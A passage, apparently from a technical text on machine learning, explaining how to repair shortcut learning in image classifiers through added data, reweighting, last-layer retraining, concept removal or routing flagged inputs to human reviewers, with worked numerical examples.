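| Black dog indoors | "Dog", 89% confidence | "Cat", 95% confidence |

The new data fixed the blind spot that the tester had found but created another. The classifier would be 100% accurate on a test set collected in the same way as the new training set.

According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), Li and others found in 2023 that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another, and they named this effect after the game Whac-a-Mole. *Peel, Don't Whack* deals with edited images, in which a generative model might replace the background or remove a watermark while leaving the label correct. Such edits could supply the missing images of indoor dogs, but any set of edits covers only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. The training data alone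 can't fill this gap, because if colour and shape always predict the same label, the data don't show which one will still predict it later.

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that researchers usually evaluate a repair by checking that the model no longer uses the known shortcut, which doesn't establish that it now uses something relevant. A safer evaluation also tests the groups the old classifier handled well and repeats the slice search on the new one.

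Data from a new source make this problem more likely, because they also bring the source's peculiarities. If all the white dogs come from one website, its watermark will predict "dog". Rolf and colleagues' skin-lesion classifier did better on images from other studies when a large study in which every lesion was benign was left out of its training data. The CheXpert repair carries a similar risk, because all the frontal images in the added data showed ill patients and all the side views showed healthy ones. Average accuracy didn't fall, but the table doesn't give separate accuracy for healthy patients in frontal images, where a new shortcut would do harm. Collecting both classes under the same conditions avoids creating such a link.

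Added data can help other groups as well as harm them. In *HiBug2*'s experiment, repairing one slice also helped others that shared its tags. The possibility of harm is still a reason to keep the old classifier until the new one has passed tests on every group that matters, including those nobody meant to change.

### Reweighting the group or withholding the answer

If the training set already contains some examples of the group, reweighting can give them more influence without collecting new data. The VISLIX experiment in effect tested this, since it changed only how often the detector was trained on photographs already in its training set. GEORGE's final step, which trains a network to do well on its worst cluster, is another form of reweighting.

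In the logistic example with only colour and shape, white dogs must make up more than 44% of the data before the first training step classifies them correctly. If there are only 10 among 1,000 animals, each would need a weight of about 80. A neural network might then memorise those ten without getting much better at classifying new white dogs. Reweighting cannot help if the training set contains no white dogs.

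Where examples exist, how training uses them can matter more than how many there are. Yu and colleagues added blond men to the full CelebA training set and reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% by retraining the last layer on a small balanced set, though average accuracy fell by 4 points. The two teams trained their networks separately, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to make last-layer retraining worth trying before paying for more photographs. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that this method and the standard reweighting methods need group labels for training, or at least for validation. A confirmed slice with a good description can supply those labels.

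A third option is to change the representation. Ahn and colleagues let a user select a concept such as "grass", find the training images most strongly associated with it, and remove that concept's direction from their representations. If the first coordinate measured colour and the second shape, a white dog at (−3, 1) would move to (0, 1), leaving only shape to learn from. This method needs no new images. In practice, a concept's direction may overlap with useful information, which the projection would also remove.

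The classifier's operators can also send the group's inputs to a person instead of using the classifier's answer. This takes effect immediately and can't create a new shortcut, because the classifier stays the same. Low confidence scores don't pick out confident errors, so the operators need another way to recognise the group without knowing the true label. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise a slice's members from their embeddings. This could be a starting point, although their network only had to separate images within one true class.

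Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs show white dogs, and the classifier mislabels 160 of these and 3% of the others, for an overall error rate of 4.5%. A recogniser flags 320 photographs, half of which show white dogs. If people label those 320, the error rate on the remaining photographs falls to about 3.3%. But the classifier still labels the other 40 white dogs, and gets about 32 of them wrong. Withholding the classifier's results also makes one group wait for a person while everyone else gets an immediate result. For a patient with an untreated collapsed lung, that delay could be dangerous unless someone can read the image at once.
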